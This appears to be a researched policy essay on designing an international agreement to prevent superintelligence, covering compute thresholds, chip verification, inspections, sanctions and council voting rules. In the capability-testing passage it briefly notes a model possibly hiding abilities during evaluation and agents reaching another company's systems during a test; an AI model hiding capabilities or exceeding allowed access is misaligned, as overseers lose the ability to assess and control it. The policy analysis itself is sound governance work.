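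*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft ban written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could test safely. Under Article II of the draft, a developer that exceeds certain numerical limits without permission is therefore presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and inspectors have to prove only that it exceeded a limit. The United States and the Soviet Union used a numerical limit in a similar way in 1974, when they agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left less room to argue about which tests were dangerous.

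### Computation, capability and use

The most common numerical test is the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. A company can estimate the total before training from the number of chips, their speed and the planned running time. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies have enough computing power for frontier work, and that governments can use access to it for enforcement. This also makes computing power contested, because some countries already restrict exports of the hardware. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) builds a treaty around a limit on training computation.

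The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. A small model trained on data about viruses may be more dangerous than a huge one that forecasts the weather. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which doesn't add to the training total. And a company could divide one large training run into several small ones unless the rule adds them together, as the European Union's AI Act does. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), but lets the developer argue otherwise.

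A capability test would measure what the system can do, such as break into computer networks or carry out AI research without help. This comes closest to measuring what people fear, and Scher and colleagues would prefer it, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training. Inspectors could test partly trained versions and stop the run if one exceeded a set limit. They might still miss an ability that appeared only when a user gave the model better tools, or that the model did not display during the test. Testing can also be unsafe, as when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems during a test.

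Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favour a trigger of this kind for American policy. They would specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and then encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and wider use of existing AI. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional" treaty. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, members would pause AI development once AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that evaluate models, judged the risks unacceptable. The treaty would have to specify what happens if the American institute found the risk acceptable and the Chinese one did not.

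Rules on use apply to what people do with a system, such as screening job applicants or running a power grid. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the argument that these rules let developers experiment without burdensome licences, but finds that they can be as onerous as rules on models, and often more so. For AGI they have a worse defect. They take effect only when someone puts the system to a regulated use, so a company could train a dangerous system and run it on its own premises for months without being covered. Rules on use do, however, cover small models in dangerous settings, which a computation limit would miss.

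A charter could use the amount of computation to determine who must notify inspectors before training, and capability tests to determine whether a run may continue and who may use the resulting model. A few rules on use, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, would apply to models of every size.

### How a fixed threshold wears out

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it will need C/gᵗ operations after t years. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the charter regulates training above that level:

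| Yearly improvement | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |

After three years, a developer could reach the same capability with 1/27 of the regulated amount, or 1/216 at the faster rate, without having to report it. An AGI convention might easily take three years to negotiate and ratify, so a threshold agreed at the start of the talks could be obsolete by the time it took effect.

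Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to 14 months. Across that interval, the capability in the example would need anything from 6.8 × 10²³ to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years, a 25-fold range. The study covered progress up to 2023 and measured how well models predicted text, which may be a poor guide to how quickly the computation needed for a skill such as hacking falls. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and a similar discovery could make a threshold obsolete within months.

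If the treaty sets the threshold, governments may have to ratify every change. If a technical secretariat can change it alone, its staff could suddenly regulate thousands of firms or exempt the largest ones. The Montreal Protocol takes a middle course. A two-thirds vote of its members, including majorities of both developing and developed countries, can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds even those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical still requires ratification. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately for security reasons, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

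The charter could also require the threshold to fall to a third of its value each year unless the council voted to keep it. If the council deadlocked, the rule would then become stricter instead of useless. But after five years a 10²⁶ threshold would be about 4 × 10²³, low enough to affect many smaller companies and some universities. An automatic decline therefore suits a reporting requirement better than a ban.

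### Military systems

The 2024 framework would commit its signatories to demilitarise AI, AGI and superintelligence, but Smitsman and colleagues do not define "demilitarise". Under a broad definition, an army could not use AGI even to translate documents or schedule truck repairs. If the term covered only weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, a military laboratory could still train a superintelligence to break codes.

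Diplomats have not resolved even the narrow version of this problem. In Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan traces the discussion to 2013, when a UN human rights investigator warned that autonomous weapons might target civilians automatically. Governments are still putting off a decision.

A ban on military use would also be very hard to check. The same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket and for an artillery brigade, and no major power would let foreigners watch its army use one. Training is easier to regulate because a military laboratory needs the same chips as a civilian one. Under the MIRI draft, each government would promise to stay within the limits itself and to stop companies from exceeding them, and inspectors would have supervised access to training data even when it is secret.

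Defence ministries would probably demand an exemption, as they have in most AI laws. But a company could then exempt a forbidden project by signing a defence contract. As a compromise, states might keep the purpose of their military models secret but let inspectors count the chips at military sites and confirm that no run exceeded the common limit. This would fall well short of demilitarisation, because it would leave most ordinary military AI alone.

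### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft measures hardware in units of the H100, an AI chip made by NVIDIA. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Its main limits are:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |
| Training with more than 10²² FLOP, up to these limits | Report and written approval required before the start |
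| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval required |
| Keeping a cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

These limits are severe. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much. The technical body could allow exceptions for activities such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. Scher and colleagues set the prohibition below the level of leading models to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they describe all their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

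Before a run above 10²² FLOP, a government would have to give the technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods from an approved list. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. A government that discovered an illegal run on its territory would have to stop it and report it.

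Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, governments would also have to move every cluster of AI chips above the limit into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days, and any transfer would need approval and 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

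MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls limits on large training runs "a solid start", but the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Without these restrictions, the hardware limit would become ineffective as quickly as the training limit. If algorithms improved threefold each year, monitors who watched clusters of more than 16 chips today would have to watch single chips in three years, and eventually home computers. The draft accepts that banning research is normally a bad idea. The ban would also be the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can work out a new algorithm on a whiteboard. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from the dangerous kind.

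### What inspectors can and cannot see

The largest data centres are easy to spot, but smaller ones are harder to find. The next table gives the MIRI authors' judgement of how easily states could find clusters of various sizes, along with a calculation of how long each cluster would take to complete a forbidden run. The calculation assumes, as the draft does for 16 chips, that the chips run at half their top speed. This overstates what a cheat could achieve, because large secret clusters are hard to operate efficiently.

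| H100s in a hidden cluster | Chance of discovery | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably easy to find | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | Hard to find | 4 months | 32 years |

Someone with 1,000 hidden chips could therefore break the draft's main limit in under two weeks, but could not complete a 10²⁶ run in any useful time, so inspectors have a reasonable chance of stopping the largest projects today. That would change if training efficiency tripled every year for three years, because the same chips could then match the capability of today's 10²⁶ models with about six weeks of training.

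*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that inspectors could immediately visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to ensure that none left. But a camera cannot show whether a chip is training a new model or answering questions with an old one. Power use and network traffic give some clues. The code and operating logs reveal much more, but they contain trade secrets, and a dishonest company could show inspectors one program and run another. The MIRI report therefore calls for inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips. It estimates that chips able to report their own activity reliably will take another two to five years to develop.

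Both sides would also have to trust the monitoring devices. *If you can't trust then verify* reports that American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians did the same in Utah. Yet the two governments never agreed on a computer chip that both could trust, because each feared the other's spies would tamper with it.

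Occasional visits would not be enough, because an illegal training run could begin and end between them. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or on average a little over two per facility. The centre compared inspection arrangements in 33 arms control treaties and expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing models.

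Some argue that governments need not wait for better technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, although some agreements would need major new infrastructure. Auditors with full access would see much more than cameras do, but only at the companies they knew about. They would also have little to build on, since outsiders still lack reliable ways to check leading developers' safety claims, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

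Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that in October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed regulating chip production instead. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models, perhaps for ten years, and make chips that can only run existing models. Inspectors could then check designs at a few factories instead of computations at thousands of sites. The training chips already in data centres would still need monitoring.

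No verification system would detect every violation, so governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, describes these numbers as political judgements about acceptable uncertainty, not technical findings. The negotiators never agreed on a number, and settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty instead. Governments negotiating an AI agreement could face a similar argument over how many undetected chips each side can tolerate.

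### Who can stop an inspection

Suppose one member suspects that another is hiding a data centre and asks for an inspection. The charter could require the council to approve it first, or let the inspection proceed unless the council stops it.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection would need votes from at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead lets any member country demand a "challenge inspection" at any site in another, and the inspection goes ahead unless the convention's 41-member council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all council members, or 31 votes, and is allowed only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

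The voting rule can determine whether an inspection goes ahead. If 15 members of a 41-member council supported an inspection, 17 opposed it and nine abstained, a rule requiring a majority of all members would block it, because it would need 21 votes in favour. Under the chemical weapons rule it would go ahead, because stopping it would take 31 votes against. Under that rule, members afraid to accuse a powerful state openly could help the inspection go ahead by abstaining.

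The chemical weapons rule is better for AI because a council that had to approve every inspection might deliberate longer than an illegal run lasted. A hostile state could misuse the rule to spy on a rival's laboratories, though the charter could make anyone who filed an abusive request pay for the inspection. The MIRI draft requires approval, and because its Executive Council acts by consensus, the United States and China could each block a challenge inspection on its own territory. Their resident inspectors at declared sites would partly compensate for these vetoes.

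A drafter would have to adapt the chemical weapons inspection procedure for AI. The accused state can delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country. That may be too little time to dismantle a chemical plant or remove thousands of chips unnoticed, but it is ample time to delete files. To protect its secrets, the state may also cover equipment and log off computers, which in a data centre would hide the evidence inspectors came for. An AI version would need to require the state to preserve logs from the moment an inspection is requested and to admit inspectors within hours.

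Challenge inspections would also work only if members requested them. In the convention's first 25 years, none did, even though some accused others of violations. A government may fear retaliation, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), co-written by a former head of the organisation that enforces the convention, points out that states have governed global risks before. The convention's record on challenge inspections suggests that an AI charter should depend mainly on routine inspections, which don't require one member to accuse another.

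### Sanctions and the temptation to cheat

Under the MIRI draft, members would first respond to a violation with diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. If these failed, they could take further steps to disrupt the offending project. One reason for gathering chips in known places is that other states could disable them more easily. Urgent shutdowns need separate rules. Milder treaties can do much less. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's right to vote after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. Losing a vote probably wouldn't deter a government that was prepared to break such a treaty.

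Cutting off the supply of new AI chips would be a harsher penalty, but it would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of them. If one of the two leading powers cheated, the most credible punishment would be for the other to abandon the limits too.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Whether restraint is rational depends on what a government expects to gain by racing while its rival holds back. Martin and Kelly present a governance proposal in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026).

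If superintelligence would endanger even the country that built it, inspections would mainly need to reassure each side that the other was keeping its word. In an invented example, each country gets 3 points if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Because of the danger, racing alone might earn only 2. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a country averages 3p points by holding back and 2p + (1 − p) by racing, so it should hold back if p is above 50 per cent.

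If racing while the rival holds back would instead bring lasting dominance, it might be worth 4 points. Mutual restraint would still be better for both countries than a mutual race, but each would be tempted to cheat. Suppose that when inspectors catch a cheat, the rival starts racing too and the cheat gets 1 point. If inspectors catch cheats with probability d, cheating is worth 4 − 3d points on average, which is less than the 3 points for restraint only if d is above one-third. Martin and Kelly's conclusion would then depend on good inspections, and a larger prize would require a higher chance of discovery.

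The calculation assumes that governments know the scores, but officials disagree about them even within one country. Inspections would help in either case. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could help the two countries cooperate more widely on risks that cross borders. The group that wrote it includes Chinese and Western researchers.

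### Non-members and companies that relocate

How long a partial agreement could last depends on how far behind the rivals are. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American advances. Researchers at MIRI think an agreement between only these two countries would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. The two would need to recruit or restrain other countries in that time.

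Controlling the chip supply is their best means of doing so. The MIRI draft would deny non-members AI chips and the machines that make them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and built on existing export controls. A country would have to accept common rules and monitoring to import advanced chips. This gives outsiders a reason to join, but it also pushes them to build their own chip industries and may deepen poorer countries' suspicion of safety rules.

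A company might respond to the limits by moving from a member country to a non-member. It could send its model abroad over the internet within hours, and its staff could follow. But under the draft, the company could not export its chips without approval, and its new host country could not buy chips from members. If the company tried to rent computing power from a data centre in a member country, inspectors there could stop the run.

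The company could still rent chips that its new host already owned. To prevent this, members would have to apply the limits to their own companies and citizens abroad, as many countries already do with laws against bribery. They could also close their markets to a company that broke the rules, though one close to building superintelligence might accept the loss.

### What blockchain records can prove

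The 2024 framework contributes to verification mainly through its permanent blockchain records. Under Article 9, developers should use such records to disclose information "whenever possible".

Such records could be useful to governments that distrust each other. Before a training run, a company could compute a digital fingerprint of its code and data and put it on the blockchain, while keeping the files themselves secret. If the company later gave an inspector different files, the fingerprints would not match. The chip registers in the MIRI draft could work the same way, so that no government could change last year's figures without detection. Article 9 also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A company might use one to prove that its recorded computation stayed below 10²² FLOP without disclosing how it trained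 the model.

All these methods protect information after someone has entered it, but none can show that the information was true or complete. Suppose a company owns 20,000 H100s and registers 16,000. Every entry could be genuine and pass every automatic check while the other 4,000 chips completed a forbidden 10²⁴ run in about three days. The blockchain would contain no sign of this, because the checks only compare entries and the unregistered chips have none. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limit, since they cover only the computation that the company recorded.

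To find the missing chips, inspectors need evidence that the company does not control. The manufacturer's records might show that it delivered 20,000 chips, the electricity bill might be too high for 16,000, or an employee might report the second building. A shared record makes such comparisons easier because the company cannot revise its figure once the discrepancy appears. Ordinary databases with digital signatures, and copies in Washington, Beijing and the inspectorate's offices, would expose most later changes as well as a blockchain would. They would also make it easier to remove an entry that revealed a security flaw or a whistleblower's name.

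## Seating the Governance Council and setting its votes

An inspector who finds 4,000 unregistered chips can only report them. A council must then decide whether to order a halt, ask for more evidence or do nothing, and its decision depends partly on who its members are and how it counts their votes. The 2024 framework lists the kinds of people who should sit on its Governance Council but doesn't specify the seats or the voting rules.

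### Too many claims on a small council

Smitsman and colleagues name seven groups that should take part in governing AGI: scientists, civil society, academics, innovators, developers, "cultural creatives" and governments. Their articles add indigenous communities, marginalised communities, people who speak for ecosystems, and the wider body of online participants, which makes eleven. They also want representation to be global and decentralised. If each group had one member from each of five world regions, the council would need 55 seats. Governments would hold five of those seats, although only they could make a company obey the council's orders.

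A smaller council would have to leave some groups without a seat. Indigenous peoples make up about 6 per cent of the world's population, so their proportional share of 15 seats would be slightly less than one. A single member would then have to speak for thousands of peoples in some 90 countries. A second indigenous seat would help, but another group would lose its seat.

One council member can represent several interests, but she has only one vote when they conflict. For example, a Māori hydrologist could bring scientific expertise, indigenous knowledge and concern for rivers to a single seat. Suppose the council votes on a data centre that would run medical AI for a poor region but drain a river to cool its machines. She might want to vote no to protect the river and yes to help the patients. If people dislike her choice, it also matters which group elected her and can replace her. A drafter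 therefore has to decide which groups get votes and which get only a right to be heard.

### Ways to fill the seats

Existing international bodies combine several methods:

| Body | Seats | Who holds them | Usual voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 | 13 states designated for their nuclear technology, 22 elected by region | Majority of those voting |
| ICAO Council | 36 | States elected in three groups: 11 of chief importance in air transport, 12 that provide the most navigation facilities, 13 for regional balance | Majority of all members |
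| UN Security Council | 15 | Five named permanent members, ten elected by region | Nine votes, with no permanent member against |
| ILO Governing Body | 56 | 28 governments, 14 employers, 14 workers | Majority of those voting |

Regional elections spread seats around the world only if the text fixes how many each region gets. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, describes an informal understanding from 1956 that one of three unassigned seats on the IAEA's Board would go to Africa and the Middle East. At the first election, in 1957, the region's second candidate, Morocco, lost. In 1961 the members approved an amendment that would guarantee the region three seats, but at the same conference they again failed to elect an African state. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which a few members called "second-class membership". The 2024 framework's promise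 of "inclusive representation" is vaguer than the understanding that failed in 1957.

Every member state also needs to be assigned to a region. Mayhew reports that twelve IAEA members belonged to no regional group in September 2026, so they could not sit on the Board.

A drafter can seat the leading powers by naming them or by writing a test that they must meet. The Security Council's five permanent members were the main victors of 1945, and none can lose its seat in an election. Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member from any of eight regions that the ten leave out. This list can change as technology spreads, but in practice it changes slowly. Around 1970 American diplomats already described the designated states as "11 de facto permanent members", according to Mayhew. A group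 of experts that began work in 1995 on criteria for being "advanced" could not agree on how much weight to give each one.

Negotiators would have the same trouble with AI. The United States and China would come first on almost any list, but the next places would depend on the measure. The Netherlands would rank high for chip-making machines and low for leading models, while the United Arab Emirates might qualify for the chips it hosts. China would object to a seat for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the United States and the agency.

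ICAO's method puts more pressure on powerful states, because even those of chief importance must win an election. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia received 80 votes when it needed 86 and lost its seat. An AI council could use the same rule to punish a power that broke the charter. But a country that hosted leading developers might stop admitting inspectors after losing its seat.

The first allocation of seats will probably last. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an expansion of the Board from 35 seats to 43, but it had still not taken effect in September 2026. Two-thirds of the members must accept the expansion, and 90 per cent of those voting must approve a list that assigns every country to a region. The ILO voted in 1986 to abolish the permanent seats of its ten leading industrial states, and that change was still not in force in 2025. A charter could avoid some of this delay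 by having the secretariat recalculate the leading states' seats every five years from published figures, without new ratifications.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the main precedent for giving votes to people outside government. Its employer and worker members vote independently of their governments and bring knowledge that ministries lack. Employers and workers also have opposed interests, and both have established organisations that can choose their representatives. AI companies could easily choose representatives too, but no comparable organisation represents everyone whose job, safety or electricity supply might depend on AGI. If governments filled the public's seats, they could pick groups friendly to them.

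Independent experts would avoid some of these problems because they would take instructions from no one. UNESCO's Executive Board began this way in 1946, with individuals chosen for their own abilities, but in 1954 the member states made them representatives of their governments. States seem willing to take advice from independent people, but much less willing to let them control a budget or give orders.

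States would need to hold most of the votes on a council that could halt training, since they would have to enforce the decision. Other groups could still have the right to propose agenda items and receive a written answer. Expertise could also come from the staff. The Millennium Project recommends that the management of a UN agency for AGI include experts and ethicists from the public and private sectors.

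### The two organs of the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues' draft ban on superintelligence avoids most disputes over seats by starting with two members, the United States and China. Under Article III, they form an Executive Council that sets policy, adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections. The Council can invite other countries to join its debates and see sensitive information, but they have no vote. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work through seven divisions, whose tasks include tracking chips, checking how people use them and controlling research.

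The draft requires consensus for "proactive" decisions, those that start with the council, so either China or the United States can block them. A decision by the technical body stands unless a council member vetoes it. If the technical body revised its list of approved training methods, for example, the change would take effect without a joint vote, but either country could strike it down alone. This lets the technical staff act quickly without forcing either government to accept a rule it opposes.

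The draft lets the technical body pause a training run that shows worrying abilities, but the veto weakens this power. Read literally, the veto would let the United States cancel a pause that affected an American company. The draft gives better protection before a run begins, because inspectors from both countries must approve the run.

A director-general heads the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. This limit makes it harder for one official to gain personal control of the body. The IAEA's director general also serves four-year terms, but the agency's Statute sets no limit on renewals, and Sigvard Eklund held the post for two decades. The Executive Council can recall the director-general, but if a recall counts as a proactive decision, either country could block it and keep a biased director-general in office until the term ended. The draft also provides no acting head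 if the two countries disagree about an appointment.

Scher and colleagues present the council as modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors. But the Board has 35 members and no veto, and its choice of director general needs approval from the General Conference, where every member of the agency has one vote. The MIRI council is closer to a UN Security Council with only two members, each holding a veto. It is deliberately small because an agreement is easier to adjust when few parties must consent. If each member independently supported a good proposal 80 per cent of the time and approval had to be unanimous, a council of two would approve 64 per cent of such proposals, a council of five 33 per cent and a council of ten 11 per cent. The draft allows new members, but each would add another veto unless the council also changed its voting rule.

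### How a voting rule distributes power

Weighted voting can reflect differences in size without giving each large member a veto. In a hypothetical council of six members, A and B hold 30 votes each and the other four hold 10 each, for a total of 100. The quota is the number of votes needed to pass a measure.

With a quota of 61, A and B cannot pass a measure by themselves, since together they have 60 votes. Neither can block a measure alone, because the other five members have 70. With a quota of 71, those 70 votes are not enough, so A and B each have a veto.

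People often measure such power with the Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf. In the 1960s he criticised the county board of Nassau, New York, where six members held 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes and a proposal needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass a proposal, and the other three, including the member with 21 votes, could never change a result.

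The index counts the combinations of members in which someone's vote is decisive, meaning that the measure passes with that vote and fails without it. A member's index is its share of all such cases. At a quota of 61, A is decisive in these combinations:

- With B and one, two or three of the four small members. There are 4, 6 and 4 ways to choose them, which makes 14.
- With all four small members but without B, which adds one.

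A and B therefore have 15 decisive cases each. Each small member has three, one when it joins only A and B, and two when it joins the other small members and either A or B. The total is 15 + 15 + 12 = 42, so A's index is 15/42, or 35.7 per cent.

At a quota of 71, A is decisive only with B and two, three or four small members, which gives 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 cases. Each small member is still decisive in three cases, but now only when it joins A, B and exactly one other small member. The total across all members falls to 34, so A's index falls to 11/34, or 32.4 per cent, even though A has gained a veto.

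The index falls because it combines the power to block with the power to get things done. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed measuring these separately. One measure is the share of winning combinations that A could defeat by leaving, and the other is the share of losing combinations that A could turn into winners by joining:

| | Quota 61 | Quota 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning combinations, out of 64 | 17 | 11 |
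| A's Banzhaf index | 35.7% | 32.4% |
| Each small member's index | 7.1% | 8.8% |
| A's power to block | 15/17 = 88% | 11/11 = 100% |
| A's power to pass measures | 15/47 = 32% | 11/53 = 21% |

A government that mainly fears new duties would prefer the higher quota, while one that wants the council to act against a rival would prefer the lower one. A negotiator who looked only at the index might tell both governments that they were slightly worse off with a quota of 71.

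All these figures are calculated as if every combination were equally likely, but in practice some alliances are more likely than others. If A and B always vote against each other, a measure can pass at a quota of 61 only when all four small members join one of them, and at 71 nothing can pass. If A and B always agree, they need one small member at 61 and two at 71, and can probably find them. Before choosing a quota, a drafter should test it against the alliances that seem likely and work out who could pass or block a measure under each.

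### Votes in proportion to investment

Forethought's proposed joint AGI project ties votes to equity, and the United States' 52 per cent share is enough to carry most decisions. On those decisions, the United States would have a voting power index of 100 per cent and every other member would have zero. Members such as Germany or Japan could argue their case, but they could not outvote the United States even if all the other members joined them.

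Forethought gives two versions of the rule for major decisions. The main proposal requires both a two-thirds vote and the consent of six of the nine founders, so New Zealand's consent counts as much as America's and any four founders can block a decision. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only the two-thirds vote. The treaty's long list of major decisions includes who gets the development contract, which countries are in good standing, and amendments to the treaty.

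At first, the United States would have 67.5 per cent of the votes, enough to amend the treaty alone under the appendix's rule. Once other countries had bought more than one percentage point of the 23 per cent of equity on sale, its share would fall below two-thirds and it would need at least one partner to pass an amendment. Sales to companies and individuals would not affect this, since those shares carry no votes.

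If countries bought all 23 points, the nine founders together would hold 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions. They could still make those decisions without any outside vote if all nine agreed. The United States would keep a veto however many points were bought, since everyone else combined would have at most 48 per cent.

Most countries would have little say under either version. The 10 per cent of equity reserved for countries in good standing would give 180 of them an average of less than 0.06 per cent each. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board of governors, so the reserved shares might bring income but no seat.

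### When the council cannot decide

The harm a deadlock does depends on what happens without a decision. A deadlock blocks training under a licensing rule, where a company needs the council's permission to train a large model, but lets it continue under a stop-order rule, where the company may train until the council orders it to stop. In the example with a quota of 71, A could use its veto to stop B's projects under a licensing rule, or to protect its own projects under a stop-order rule. Where the danger is serious, the charter should therefore require votes to permit an activity rather than to halt it.

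Rivals could abuse such a rule. China might refuse every American request, even for harmless medical research, until the United States dropped its export controls, and the United States could do the same to China. The MIRI draft's exceptions for activities such as medicine would leave fewer requests to block. Each country's need for the other's approval might also encourage restraint. If it did not, one of them would probably leave the agreement.

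The Council needs a way to pass some measures that a minority has blocked. A measure that received at least 61 votes but fewer than 71 could return after 30 days and pass with 61, so the minority could delay it to allow negotiation but not block it indefinitely. Technical standards could follow ICAO's practice, where two-thirds of the Council can adopt a standard and it takes effect unless a majority of member states reject it, with states that do not respond counted as accepting it.

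Publicity is a weaker remedy because it can embarrass a government but cannot overturn its vote. Since 2022, the UN General Assembly has met to debate every veto in the Security Council, normally within ten working days.

A larger council would make agreement harder in some ways. When IAEA members discussed a Board of 44 in the 1980s, the United States warned of slower consensus, higher costs and more bargaining between political blocs. Mayhew reports that Italy, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Sweden replied that a bigger Board would be more transparent and make more countries feel responsible. Both arguments have merit, but the American concern is more serious under consensus than under majority voting, where one extra member rarely stops a decision.

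### Capture by the industry

Companies can gain control of a regulator without holding any seats on it. They know more than its staff about their own systems, and can offer inspectors much better pay. Seats would make this influence more direct. If a 16-member council copied the ILO's proportions, it would have eight governments, four companies and four members from civil society. The companies would need the support of only four governments to tie a vote 8–8 and defeat any new rule.

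The ILO's experience suggests that this could happen even with strong opponents present. In 2012, during a dispute over the right to strike, its employers' group would not agree on a list of cases for the committee that reviews breaches of labour standards, so the committee examined no individual cases that year. If AI companies could withhold agreement in the same way, they could block an inspection programme without winning any argument about safety.

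AI developers could claim Council seats as a right, as uranium producers did when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was being founded. In 1956 Belgium, then a major uranium supplier, argued that there would be no atomic agency without the producers. The first IAEA Board reserved two seats for Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal to share, a category that later disappeared from the Statute. The developers' claim would have some merit, because inspectors would depend on their cooperation. But a right to explain the technology and contest a proposed rule would meet most of that need without giving developers a vote.

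Forethought would give companies a share of the profits but no votes. A company could still gain influence, because the project would hire one to build its AI. That company could know far more than the project's governors about what the system could do, and the governors might hesitate to replace the company halfway through. They would need their own engineers with full access to the system.

Even if companies were excluded, their host governments would still sit on the council. A country whose economy depended on one developer might protect it as firmly as the developer's own lobbyists would. ICAO bars Council members from voting on disputes to which they are a party. An AI charter could have a similar rule barring governments from voting on measures against companies on their territory.

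The rule against voting on one's own case can give a rival a veto when votes are weighted. Suppose A cannot vote on a case about its own company. The other members have 70 votes, and a decision needs 61 per cent of them, or 43. The four small members have only 40 votes together, so nothing can pass without A's rival, B. If a decision instead needed a simple majority of the remaining votes, or 36, the four small members could decide without B, and B would need only one of them. A would be more likely to accept this threshold.

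### Whether great powers need a veto

Many diplomats would call these refinements pointless because the United States and China would never join a body that could outvote them. The history of the Security Council supports this view, since the great powers insisted on the veto in 1945 and American support for the UN would have been doubtful without it. Scher and colleagues expect the strongest states to join only if an agreement serves their security and economic interests.

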